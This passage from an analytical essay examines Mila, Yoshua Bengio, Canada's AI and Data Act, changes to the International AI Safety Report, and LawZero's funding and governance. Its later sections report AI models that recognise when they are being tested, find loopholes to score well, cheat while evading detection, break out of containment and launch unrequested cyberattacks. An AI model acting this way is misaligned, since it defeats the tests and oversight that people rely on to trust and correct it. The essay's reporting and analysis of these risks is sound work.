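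The experiments have limits. Participants read five headlines once, while the critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every harm nine out of ten, whereas a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with one grant has to choose. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went too far when it cited the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

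Warnings about extinction may not be very effective. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Campaigners who want public support for strict AI laws therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms, even if extinction worries them most.

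### Does the money follow?

Public concern and research funding can change independently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, notes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that concern about catastrophic risk distracts individuals from present harms, but do not settle how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

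Brown's Data Science Institute (2025) said that work on existential risk had strong political and financial support, while US government cuts fell disproportionately on the universities and civil society groups that study AI's social effects. Even if that is accurate, the cuts were part of a much wider reduction in public research spending, so they don't show that concern about extinction diverted money from this work. Private donors have also moved to support work on AI's social effects. In October 2025, ten philanthropic leaders, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, launched a coalition that the institute called promising.

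A change in a field's share of funding can also mislead. If an institute spends C$2 million on fairness research and a donor gives it another C$2 million for work on catastrophic risk, fairness research falls from 100 per cent of the total to 50 per cent without losing any money. It loses money only if the donor would otherwise have paid for fairness research, or if managers cut the fairness budget because the institute now seems to be doing enough about AI's dangers. Mila's accounts can't rule out either possibility for the donations that supported Bengio's safety and policy work.

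Fairness research and existential-risk research are both small compared with ordinary AI research. In the Obsolete interview, Bengio guessed that the share of machine-learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from about 0.1 per cent to "maybe" 5 per cent. Even if he was right, fairness research could draw far more people and money from the other 95 per cent than from those 5 per cent.

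### Did the two sides want different laws?

The federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a privacy bill. Responses to the act could show whether people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms would ask Parliament for different things.

In April 2023, 75 researchers and start-ups urged Parliament to pass the act within weeks. Mila coordinated their letter and Bengio signed it, according to BetaKit's *Academics, CEOs push for AI regulation*. The signatories called the proposal "directionally sound", according to Tech Newsday's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* (2023). They also said it balanced protection with "the imperative for innovation". Several of them ran companies, so the supporters were not simply a group of people who feared extinction.

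The law professor Michael Geist also wanted a law but did not share their confidence in this one. In *Why the government should hit the regenerate button on its AI bill*, Geist (2023) objected that the act had so little detail that the government had to publish a companion document about its intentions. Teresa Scassa, another law professor, saw no reason to hurry. She told The Logic, in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law*, that the necessary regulations would take at least two years after the act passed.

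Civil society groups then organised against the bill. *Advocates demand proper consideration for AI regulation* (2023), from ICLMG, a Canadian civil liberties coalition, reported that 45 organisations and experts complained in September 2023 that a privacy bill was the wrong place for AI regulation. In another letter, 30 signatories blamed "a process biased heavily toward narrow industry interests", according to ICLMG's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation*.

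On 5 February 2024, Bengio asked MPs on the House of Commons industry committee to pass the act soon, with some amendments. Tech Newsday's *Pass Canadian AI law as soon as possible, expert tells Parliament* (2024) contrasted him with experts who wanted the government to redraft it or consult the public first. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he told the committee that voluntary codes were useful for a quick start but did not guarantee what companies would do.

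One witness at the same hearing wanted the act to recognise a wider range of harms. The witness praised the EU's AI law for counting harm to the public interest, to groups and to vulnerable people, and considered this approach closer to the Montreal Declaration (House of Commons, 2024). Parliament could have added both those harms and strict rules for the most powerful models to the same act.

By April 2024 the opposition had grown to nearly 60 organisations, companies and individuals, who asked the minister to withdraw the act, according to ICLMG's *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024). Their objections to its content varied, but in their letter, which ICLMG published, they agreed that the government had failed to properly consult Indigenous rights-holders, civil society and others, and that the bill therefore lacked "democratic legitimacy". Maclure,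 the panel's strongest sceptic about superintelligence, had listed the same act among the laws that Canada and Europe needed. Opinions on the bill thus didn't follow opinions on catastrophic risk.

Bengio's forecast that human-level AI might be only five years away helps explain his hurry. If a new consultation took two years and the regulations another two, four of those years would be gone. People concerned about discrimination also had a reason to hurry, because every year without a law meant more victims, but many of them feared that a weak act would be hard to replace. In this dispute, worry about catastrophe put more pressure on the time available to consult the people affected than on attention to present harms.

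When the act died, Canada still had a voluntary code for generative AI, but neither Bengio nor the bill's critics had the binding law they wanted.

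## What does the International AI Safety Report say about both kinds of risk?

While Canadian MPs argued over the AI and Data Act, Bengio was leading the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI's dangers. The versions of May 2024 and January 2025 covered both present harms and catastrophic risk, with separate sections on bias and on loss of control. The February 2026 edition still has a section on loss of control but none on bias, privacy, the environment or copyright, because it concentrates on risks from the most capable AI systems. It still covers some harms short of catastrophe, including deepfakes and, in a new section, emotional dependence on chatbots.

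### A commission from Bletchley Park

In November 2023 the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Attending countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). He was still Mila's scientific director at the time, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK* records.

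The summit's declaration allowed for either a broad or a narrow report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recall in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the declaration emphasised safety risks from frontier AI, such as misuse and problems of control, but also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

Rules published by the UK government gave Bengio, as chair, the final decision on the scope, writers and exact wording of the report's first two versions. That is a lot of authority for someone campaigning on one of the report's subjects. But the January 2025 edition is much more cautious than Bengio's own warnings. It describes a broad consensus that AI at the time could not cause a loss of control, and gives expert opinions on the risk in the coming years that range from "implausible" to "likely".

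### Who writes the report, and how much of it comes from Mila?

The chair appoints a writing group, which summarises existing research. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to the advisory panel of senior researchers, including Hinton and Russell. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so some reviewers worked for firms whose products the report discusses. The writers decide which comments to accept.

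Governments nominate most members of the advisory panel, and the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) name one each. Members advise the chair and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. They give technical feedback but don't vote on the conclusions.

The International AI Safety Report does not recommend specific policies. It can describe dangers that a safety test misses, for example, but it does not recommend that governments require a better test. Bengio's proposals to license powerful models are therefore his own, and a disclaimer in the report separates its contents from the chair's views.

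Each edition of the report lists only one writer from Mila, counting lead writers but not Bengio. The interim edition lists 16 writers in total, the January 2025 edition 29 and the 2026 edition 33. The institute had more influence over the leadership of the first two editions, because Sören Mindermann of Mila was their scientific lead. None of the 2026 edition's two lead writers and three chapter leads came from Mila, though Mindermann advised the chair during the planning. By then Bengio was affiliated with LawZero as well as Mila.

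Mila's administrative role in the report has grown. Mila shares the secretariat with the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. The interim edition lists one secretariat member from Mila, the next edition lists two, and the 2026 edition lists five out of fourteen. Benjamin Prud'homme, who used to run AI for Humanity, is listed in all three. His involvement connects Mila's social-impact team to the organising of the report rather than to its research.

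Shalaleh Rismani, one of the 2026 edition's four core writers and its only writer from Mila, had studied measures of AI ethics and psychological harm from AI. AJung Moon, her co-author on the ethics measures, was an informal reviewer. The list of contributors doesn't say which passages Rismani wrote, but she is an example of a researcher who has worked on present harms and also helped write a major report on catastrophic risk.

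### Three editions since Bletchley

The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May, in time for a summit in Seoul. It had 75 contributors and a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN.

The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025. It had 96 contributors, and the OECD had joined the panel. The report was slightly out of date when it appeared, because OpenAI had announced test results for a new model, o3, after the writing was finished on 5 December 2024. Bengio added a note explaining that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

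The team published two shorter updates before the next edition. After the October 2025 update, it explained that AI was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, from the 2026 launch.

The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, and had more than 100 contributors. It refers to nominees from "over 30 countries", but lists 29 countries and three international organisations. The United States is absent from the list, though it had nominated an official from its Department of Commerce for both earlier editions. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on drafts but declined to support the final text. Its reasons are unclear. The 29 countries that remained include China, India, Canada and the UK.

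Governments back the report by nominating an adviser, which doesn't commit them to its findings or to any policy. The absence of the US is still awkward because many of the companies that would have to reduce these risks are American.

### How do the authors classify the risks?

The report is about general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks. A program built only to rank job applications is outside its scope, so even the broader editions left out part of what fairness researchers study.

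Within that scope, the authors sort risks by how the harm comes about:

- **Malicious use:** someone uses AI to do harm, for example to run a fraud or attack a computer network.
- **Malfunctions:** AI causes harm that its users did not intend, for example by giving false medical advice.
- **Systemic risks:** harm comes from the widespread use of AI across society, for example through the loss of many jobs.

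The EU's AI law uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, for the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

These categories mix present harms with catastrophic risks. Fake pornography and biological weapons both come under malicious use. In the January 2025 edition, bias and loss of control both counted as malfunctions, which fits Bengio's argument that discrimination is part of the wider problem of making AI do what people want. But the two had separate sections, so one could be removed without rewriting the other.

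### What changed between 2025 and 2026?

The table below gives each risk section's approximate length in pages, calculated from the starting pages in the two tables of contents.

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Unreliable systems | 4 | 5 |
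| Bias | 8 | no section |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Jobs | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | no section | 7 |
| Unequal access to AI research and development | 4 | no section |
| Market concentration | 5 | no section |
| Environment | 11 | no section |
| Privacy | 5 | no section |
| Copyright | 5 | no section |
| **Total** | **87** | **51** |

Bias and five other subjects lost their own sections. Together the six had filled about 38 of the 87 pages, or 44 per cent. In 2025 the environment had slightly more space than loss of control.

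The new edition of the report has less text on catastrophic risk than the previous one, but the subject takes up a larger share of the part on risks. The sections on loss of control and on biological and chemical weapons are each about two pages shorter. The whole part on risks shrank from 87 pages to 51, so these two subjects and cyberattacks now fill 43 per cent of it (22 pages), compared with 30 per cent (26 pages) a year earlier.

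Fairness had already lost a separate section before the 2026 edition. The interim edition had about two pages on the risk of bias and another three on technical ways to reduce it, including a part on whether fairness was achievable in general-purpose AI at all. The January 2025 edition had no separate section on those methods. It probably merged them into its section on bias, which was four times as long as the interim edition's and has a summary that discusses ways to reduce bias. The 2026 edition, by contrast, reduced the coverage of fairness rather than moving it.

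The 2026 edition still covers some questions of fairness in other parts. It notes that AI performs worse in languages that are rare in its training data, and estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with over half in some countries. But it no longer has a section where a government could find the evidence on discrimination in one place.

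### Why did the authors drop bias?

Bengio and colleagues say that the new edition is narrower, and name bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as subjects that the previous one covered. They wanted to focus on "emerging risks", which they define as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his foreword, Bengio says the team made the change after "extensive consultation", though he doesn't say there whom they consulted.

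The International AI Safety Report bases its reasoning on what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but researchers need time to measure its effects. A government that acts early may adopt rules that don't work, and one that waits for proof may act too late. According to the report, this dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, so a careful summary of the evidence is most useful there. The report leaves the broader social effects to other assessments, including one by a new scientific panel at the UN.

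This choice makes sense as a way to use limited space, because regulators can consult years of research on discrimination but have much less to go on when asking whether a chatbot could help to make a virus. But uncertainty alone can't explain the choice. The report describes the evidence on harm from AI-generated media as robust, and it still covers that subject. Bias also seems unsettled, since the January 2025 edition reported newly discovered and subtler forms of it and found that no combination of techniques could fully solve the problem.

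The word "frontier" explains more of the selection. Better image generators make more convincing deepfakes, and better models of biology could help someone who wants to make a weapon more than current ones do. Bias doesn't obviously get worse as models become more capable. On this reading, the International AI Safety Report kept the harms that grow with AI's abilities, whether or not they already hurt people.

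### Findings on present harms

The January 2025 edition covers discrimination more fully than any other in the series. Bengio and his co-authors found that general-purpose AI frequently shows bias based on race, gender, culture, age, disability and political opinion. This bias can lead to unequal shares of resources and the neglect of whole groups. Developers can reduce it, but doing so sometimes makes the AI less accurate or weakens privacy.

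In 2026 the clearest evidence of unequal harm concerned fake sexual images. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release, highlights a study of 20 popular "nudify" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. Nineteen of them specialise in undressing women. In another study, 15 per cent of British adults had seen pornographic deepfakes, according to Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's coverage. These figures leave little doubt that the problem is common and falls mainly on women. They don't show how many victims there are, because many people may have seen images of the same few celebrities. The safety report itself found little systematic data on how widespread and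 severe such abuse is.

The new section on human autonomy covers a different present harm. Tens of millions of people use "AI companion" apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people. Antena 3 cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users are highly emotionally attached to it. If the same were true of the 700 million people who use leading AI systems each week, that would be about a million people.

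The International AI Safety Report found no clear evidence that chatbots cause mental health problems. People who are already lonely may use chatbots more, so a survey that finds users are lonely can't establish whether chatbots made them lonely. Randomly assigning people to use a companion app or go without one would provide better evidence.

### Findings on catastrophic risk

The January 2025 edition reported experiments in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access. One company raised its rating of the risk from "low" to "medium". During 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

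Failing to rule out a danger in a test doesn't show that the danger exists. A novice with a good plan still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the International AI Safety Report says it is difficult to judge how much these obstacles still protect people. Much of the relevant research is also classified. But the companies had a commercial reason to find their models safe, so their decision to add safeguards is fairly strong evidence that the concern was serious.

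Loss of control is the less certain of the two dangers. The 2026 edition, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, still concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. But it reported with concern that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, and to find loopholes that let them score well without doing the task properly. If a model refuses to sabotage a fictional company's records because it has recognised a test, its refusal is little evidence of what it would do inside a real company.

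Bengio said at the launch that researchers had examined the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and that the difference between the models' behaviour in tests and in ordinary use was "not a coincidence". He told Transformer that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year. The difference in behaviour supports one part of the argument about loss of control, that people may fail to notice dangerous behaviour in time. It doesn't establish that a model would try to escape human control, or that it would succeed.

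Cyberattacks lie between the two kinds of risk. Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI to attack computer systems, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the weaknesses in real software. The same ability helps people repair the software, and the International AI Safety Report says it is unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

### Is the new scope a mistake?

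The report is easy to criticize using the argument by Richards and his colleagues at Mila that attention is finite. People can care about both kinds of harm, as Bengio insisted in 2023, but a report has limited space. The team he led had to choose what to cover, and it left out discrimination, among other subjects.

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years may also find the International AI Safety Report too slow, because it summarises published research annually, and too timid, because it doesn't recommend policies. The two updates partly addressed the first complaint. The case against recommending policies is that governments as different as China's and Ukraine's are more likely to cooperate on a description of the evidence than on a list of laws. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Jocelyn Maclure, who doubt that loss of control is a realistic prospect, could ask why it gets eight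 pages when discrimination has no section. The report's answer is the evidence dilemma: if the sceptics are wrong, proof may arrive too late to be useful.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords to the 2026 edition, came closer to the concerns of people who wanted a broad report. He wrote that safety in India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, and he called for fair access to computing power and data. The previous edition had a section on inequality in that access. He also listed concentration of power among the wider effects the new edition reviews, though that edition no longer has a section on market concentration.

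Bengio complained to Transformer that the media and the public pay too little attention to how AI could entrench monopolies or help politicians hold on to power. It is odd, then, that the report he chairs dropped its section on the subject closest to this complaint. This cut is the hardest to defend on the report's own terms, since a few companies' control over the most capable AI is surely a risk that arises at the frontier.

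The *International AI Safety Report* mainly responds to people worried about present harms by saying that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would cover the broader subjects. Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five months after the edition of the safety report that relied on it. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists its seven areas, which include human rights, information and democracy, as well as child safety and the environment. None of the seven headings mentions bias, privacy or copyright, although human rights could include the first two.

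The UN panel covers present harms in some detail. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel documents links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. The February report did not go that far. The panel also found that the US has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, which is the kind of inequality Vaishnaw had in mind.

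The UN report also covers catastrophic risk. According to Xinhua, Bengio said at its release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. Tanner and colleagues summarised a policy meeting where participants saw considerable overlap between the UN report and the safety report, including on jobs, biological risks, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. The safety report now largely leaves the broader social questions to the UN, whose panel studies both kinds of risk.

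## Why was LawZero founded outside Mila, and what still ties them?

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI, eight months before the 2026 safety report appeared. LawZero says it chose its structure to protect itself from commercial and political pressure. That reason has become less convincing since two governments promised most of its money. Size explains the separation better, because LawZero may soon spend more each year than Mila. Bengio still holds posts at both, and Mila's chief executive sits on LawZero's board, but LawZero's main announcements name nobody from Mila's fairness or social-impact teams.

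### Bengio gives up two directorships

Bengio stepped down as scientific director of IVADO, the Montreal research consortium, on 25 March 2025, according to IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025). Three days later he left the same post at Mila. Mila created a new position for him, founder and scientific advisor, and made Laurent Charlin of HEC Montréal interim director with immediate effect (Mila, 2025). Bengio left the Mila director's post more than nine weeks before LawZero's launch on 3 June, although some reports date his departure to the launch.

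Bengio said he stepped down because his new work on AI safety was "difficult to reconcile with the administrative obligations" of running Mila's research, and IVADO gave much the same explanation. He left his posts at Mila and IVADO at the same time, so he probably wanted to free up time rather than break with Mila. A press release probably wouldn't mention a quarrel, but Valérie Pisano, Mila's president and chief executive, later joined LawZero's board, which would be surprising after a bitter split.

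Bengio still had an academic base for work on catastrophic risk when he launched LawZero. He remained a core academic member of Mila, sat on its Scientific Council and kept his Canada CIFAR AI Chair there. He continued to supervise dozens of master's and doctoral students at Université de Montréal. He also stayed on IVADO's scientific committee and continued to co-lead a research group there on AI safety and alignment.

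Mila planned to look for a permanent director among its own professors first, and outside only if necessary. Hugo Larochelle took over on 2 September, according to Mila (2025). He had collaborated with Bengio for more than 20 years. The Scientific Council, which Larochelle now chairs, had helped to appoint the seven-member committee that selected him. Bengio belonged to the Council, but this doesn't show that he influenced the result.

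### Where does LawZero's money come from?

LawZero had raised US$30 million in donations by its launch, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. The donors included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). LawZero (2025) did not publish how much each gave.

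In August 2025 the Gates Foundation added a grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero (2025) did not disclose the amount but said its total funding had passed US$35 million. The grant may therefore have been around US$5 million, unless other donors also contributed over the summer.

This was a lot for a new research group, but Bengio told Axios at the launch that US$30 million would pay for only about 18 months of its basic research, or until about the end of 2026. By February 2026 LawZero had about 30 employees and wanted more than 100, The Globe and Mail reported. It expected to spend most of its money on computing power.

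Governments were the obvious next source of funding. In February, the Canadian and German ministers discussed working with LawZero, and their joint declaration listed its research as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reported that LawZero couldn't say at that stage how much money it wanted.

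On 16 September 2026, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal, the Canadian and German governments announced up to C$300 million in funding. Canada is to provide C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's Polish news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The report valued the German share at more than C$160 million, which would take the total slightly over C$300 million. An AFP story, published by Unternehmen-Heute as *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, put the German share at exactly half. The two governments probably agreed on round numbers in their own currencies.

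The table compares these sums with Mila's income of C$57.2 million in 2024–25. It converts US dollars at the rate in Uno TV's *Canadá y Alemania quieren una IA "segura y ética"*, a Mexican report that valued C$300 million at US$215 million.

| Source of LawZero's money | Amount | In Canadian dollars | Years of Mila's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors, by June 2025 | US$30 million | about 42 million | 0.7 |
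| Donors, by August 2025 (including the sum above) | over US$35 million | over 49 million | 0.9 |
| Canada, September 2026 | C$150 million | 150 million | 2.6 |
| Germany, September 2026 | €100 million | about 150 million | 2.6 |

Canada's share alone is three times the C$50 million that its national AI strategy gave the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). It is also about eleven times the amount Mila's July 2025 registration lists from CIFAR and the federal industry department.

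LawZero doesn't have this money yet. BetaKit wrote that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) announced "up to" that amount, so the governments may pay less. The announcement contains no payment schedule, end date or list of results that LawZero must deliver first. The full sum would come to C$60 million a year if paid over five years, slightly more than Mila's whole annual income, or about half of Mila's income if paid over ten.

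Germany's digital ministry said that the German half of the public money would support research and development at LawZero's new office in Berlin. If it does, that half will pay for work on a different continent from Mila. The Canadian half will probably go largely to the computing centre that LawZero plans to set up in Canada with two companies, Hypertec and 5C.

### Is LawZero protected from outside pressure?

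At its launch, LawZero said it had chosen to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", which could compromise safety. In 2023, Bengio had asked the US Senate for similarly independent laboratories.

Mila is also a nonprofit, so this can't be the whole explanation. The two organisations differ more in purpose. Mila has industrial partners, sells training and advice, and receives public money partly to help businesses adopt AI. Suppose a safety team at Mila found that a partner's AI agents deceived their users. The company could threaten to end the partnership if the team published, and Mila's managers would have to consider the lost income. A separate organisation that does only safety research has fewer such relationships to protect.

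LawZero has some commercial ties too, though. Its donors now include Nvidia, whose chips run most advanced AI and whose sales grow when companies build larger models. The amount of Nvidia's gift isn't public, so it could be too small to matter. LawZero also relied from the start on donors who already worried about existential risk, and a funder with strong opinions can influence research without seeking a profit.

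Government pressure is now the more serious problem. If LawZero receives the full C$300 million and has raised nothing else from donors since August 2025, governments will have supplied about 86 per cent of its money (C$300 million of roughly C$349 million). It could survive losing one private donor much more easily than losing either government.

The ministers also said they wanted more than safety. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, presented the investment as a way to strengthen "sovereign" AI, meaning technology that Canada controls. Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, stressed competitiveness and jobs. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, said the two countries wanted to turn research into reliable products. When someone at the conference asked Solomon whether AI posed an existential risk, he avoided a direct answer and said, "We take all the risks seriously."

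There are legitimate reasons for this. Governments have to justify large grants to taxpayers, and a safe AI system that nobody uses would protect few people. But the arrangement could cause trouble if LawZero's researchers decided that a system needed two more years of tests while a minister wanted to show it to voters before an election. LawZero would find it hard to refuse the minister while payments were still to come.

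Having two government funders with different voters and industries reduces the danger, since neither can easily dictate LawZero's research. So does having a board with no serving politician. The governments were also interested months before the alarming AI warnings that filled the news in the week of the announcement, so they weren't simply reacting to a scare. Still, the claim of insulation fit LawZero much better in 2025, when it lived on donations, than it does now that it expects most of its money from two governments.

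### Could Mila have housed the project?

Mila incubated LawZero, giving the project a home and practical support until it could operate on its own. The early donors didn't need a separate organisation to fund this kind of work. One of them, Open Philanthropy, had backed research on the risks of advanced AI at Mila years before.

Mila could also have employed full-time staff for the work, up to a point. University research depends heavily on students, who need their own results for a thesis and leave when they graduate. This suits a project made up of many small questions better than a large piece of software, because a student might build one component in an unusual way and leave before anyone else understands it. But Mila can hire engineers too. It already employs people to build tools such as Infrared, and it has a studio for applied work on AI safety. LawZero had roughly 15 researchers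 at its launch, who would have fitted into an institute of Mila's size.

A team of more than 100 would have changed Mila, which had only 71 staff of its own in 2020–21, though it has grown since. At C$60 million a year, Bengio's project would have cost more than everything else at the institute. Pisano would have been running mainly a safety laboratory, and professors of robotics or medical imaging could reasonably have asked why one colleague's theory deserved more than half the budget.

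The Berlin office would also have been awkward for Mila. It could have opened a branch in Germany, but it would have had to explain to Quebec's economy ministry why it was managing German-funded research there. A single-project nonprofit can put its staff wherever its funders want them.

LawZero's managers can also decide what its researchers work on, which Mila's scientific director cannot. LawZero can hire people solely to build Scientist AI, its planned non-agentic system, and turn away those who disagree with that goal. Bengio believed that human-level AI might be a few years away, so he probably valued being able to direct a whole team more than having another hundred independent colleagues.

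Secrecy might also have become a difficulty, because Bengio wanted defence laboratories to classify some of their countermeasures. Academics expect to discuss their results, and doctoral students can't easily build a career on work they can't publish. But LawZero didn't mention secrecy in its launch announcement and promised to treat AI as a global public good, so secrecy probably played a small part at most.

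LawZero didn't give size or control over staff as reasons for separation in its announcement, but an academic institute would have found those needs hardest to meet. Protection from companies is a weaker reason, because Mila could have put the project under its own rules and paid for it only with donations. Protection from governments is weaker still, since LawZero later sought far more public money than Mila receives.

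Being outside Mila also means that LawZero's staff will face less day-to-day criticism from researchers with other priorities. Inside Mila, they would have worked near fairness researchers and had to defend their work to colleagues like Blake Richards, who doubted that a rogue superintelligence was a priority. LawZero can recruit people who share its assumptions, which makes it faster but also makes a mistaken assumption harder to notice.

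### What does an operating partner do?

In June and August 2025 LawZero called Mila its "operating partner", without saying what that meant. An operating partner usually handles a young organisation's routine work, such as payroll, accounting, contracts and office space, so the founders don't have to set these up immediately. Mila's accounts are consistent with this. They record LawZero as a special project with matching revenue, so Mila seems to have managed the project's money without paying for it from its ordinary budget.

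If that is what the partnership involved, the tie was practical rather than scientific. Sharing an accountant would not by itself lead researchers at Mila and LawZero to write a joint paper on discrimination and loss of control.

The arrangement may have ended or shrunk. In its descriptions of itself from January and September 2026, LawZero mentions no tie to Mila except that it began there. The omission is weak evidence by itself, because organisations often shorten the paragraph at the bottom of a press release. By early 2026, LawZero also had a vice-president of development and operations, Catherine Saine, whose department could do much of what Mila had done before.

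### Who belongs to both?

Bengio is the most important link between Mila and LawZero. He founded LawZero and is its scientific director, and at Mila he kept the right to supervise students and a seat on the council that discusses the institute's research. His Mila students who work on AI safety are close to LawZero's ideas, even if they don't work for LawZero.

Pisano provides a link at the level of management. In January 2026 she became one of LawZero's first six directors, alongside Bengio, according to LoiZéro (2026), which is the organisation's French name. Two of the six therefore had posts at Mila. The others were:

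- Maria Eitel, the chair, who founded the Nike Foundation and Girl Effect, an organisation for teenage girls in poverty;
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former judge;
- the historian Yuval Noah Harari;
- Sir John Rose, former chief executive of the engineering company Rolls-Royce.

Former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven joined a separate advisory council. By September, LawZero also listed former New Zealand prime minister Jacinda Ardern among its board and council members. The board and council planned to focus on fundraising, computing power and growth abroad in LawZero's first year.

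Pisano's two roles could help the organisations cooperate, for example by sharing a course or a computer cluster, but they could also put her in an uncomfortable position. In September 2026 Solomon's department was promising money to LawZero and talking to Mila about separate funding for open-source AI. If the government had enough money for only one of them, Pisano's loyalties to the two would conflict. Directors normally withdraw from such decisions, which solves the legal problem but excludes the person who knows both organisations best.

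The third link is LawZero's researchers, many of whom had connections to Mila, according to BetaKit. They may work at both places and carry ideas between them, or they may be former students who have left Mila for good, in which case LawZero would be taking safety researchers away from the institute. Even if LawZero grew from 30 people to 100 and hired all 70 from Mila, it would take less than 5 per cent of a community of over 1,500. But Mila's safety researchers are a much smaller group, and losing even a dozen could leave few for a fairness researcher to work with.

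### Does anyone at LawZero come from fairness or social-impact work?

None of the directors is a fairness researcher. Pisano comes closest, because as Mila's chief executive she is responsible for its social-impact work, including AI for Humanity. She also co-founded the Mobïus Bias Project, an initiative on diversity and women's leadership. Eitel has worked for years on problems facing girls in poor countries. Both women could ask good questions about who might not benefit from a new AI system, but a board meets only occasionally and doesn't design experiments.

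In its main announcements of 2025 and 2026, LawZero did not name anyone from Golnoosh Farnadi's or AJung Moon's laboratories, or from the AI for Humanity team, as holding a post there. Such announcements rarely mention junior employees, so a few of the 30 or so staff may well have worked on bias or social impact before. But if fairness were a major part of its research, LawZero would probably have appointed someone with that background to a senior post and announced it.

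This matters because discrimination was part of LawZero's stated purpose. At its launch, LawZero listed "algorithmic bias" among the dangers its work should reduce, together with deliberate misuse and loss of control. The funding announcement of September 2026 is short, but it covers sovereignty, scientific breakthroughs and a computing centre without mentioning discrimination. LawZero has kept close ties to Mila through Bengio and Pisano, but its ties to the people there who study unequal treatment are far weaker, if they exist.

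## What is LawZero building, and could it work?

LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world and predict events without goals of its own. One of its main uses would be to check what other AI systems are about to do and block dangerous actions. The design addresses a real weakness in the way companies train AI, and Bengio's team published a paper with a mathematical argument for it in July 2026. But the argument depends on two quantities that nobody can yet measure, and the team has not yet shown that it holds for a working system. The paper's examples of harm also leave out discrimination, which LawZero named at its launch as one of the dangers it wanted to reduce.

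### How can an AI system get goals that nobody chose?

In 2026 AI agents broke out of the closed environments meant to contain them, cheated on their tasks while trying to avoid detection, and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September 2026, Bengio traced this behaviour to the two main stages of training.

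In the first stage, a model learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. People write in pursuit of goals, so the model also picks up patterns of persuading, competing and trying to survive.

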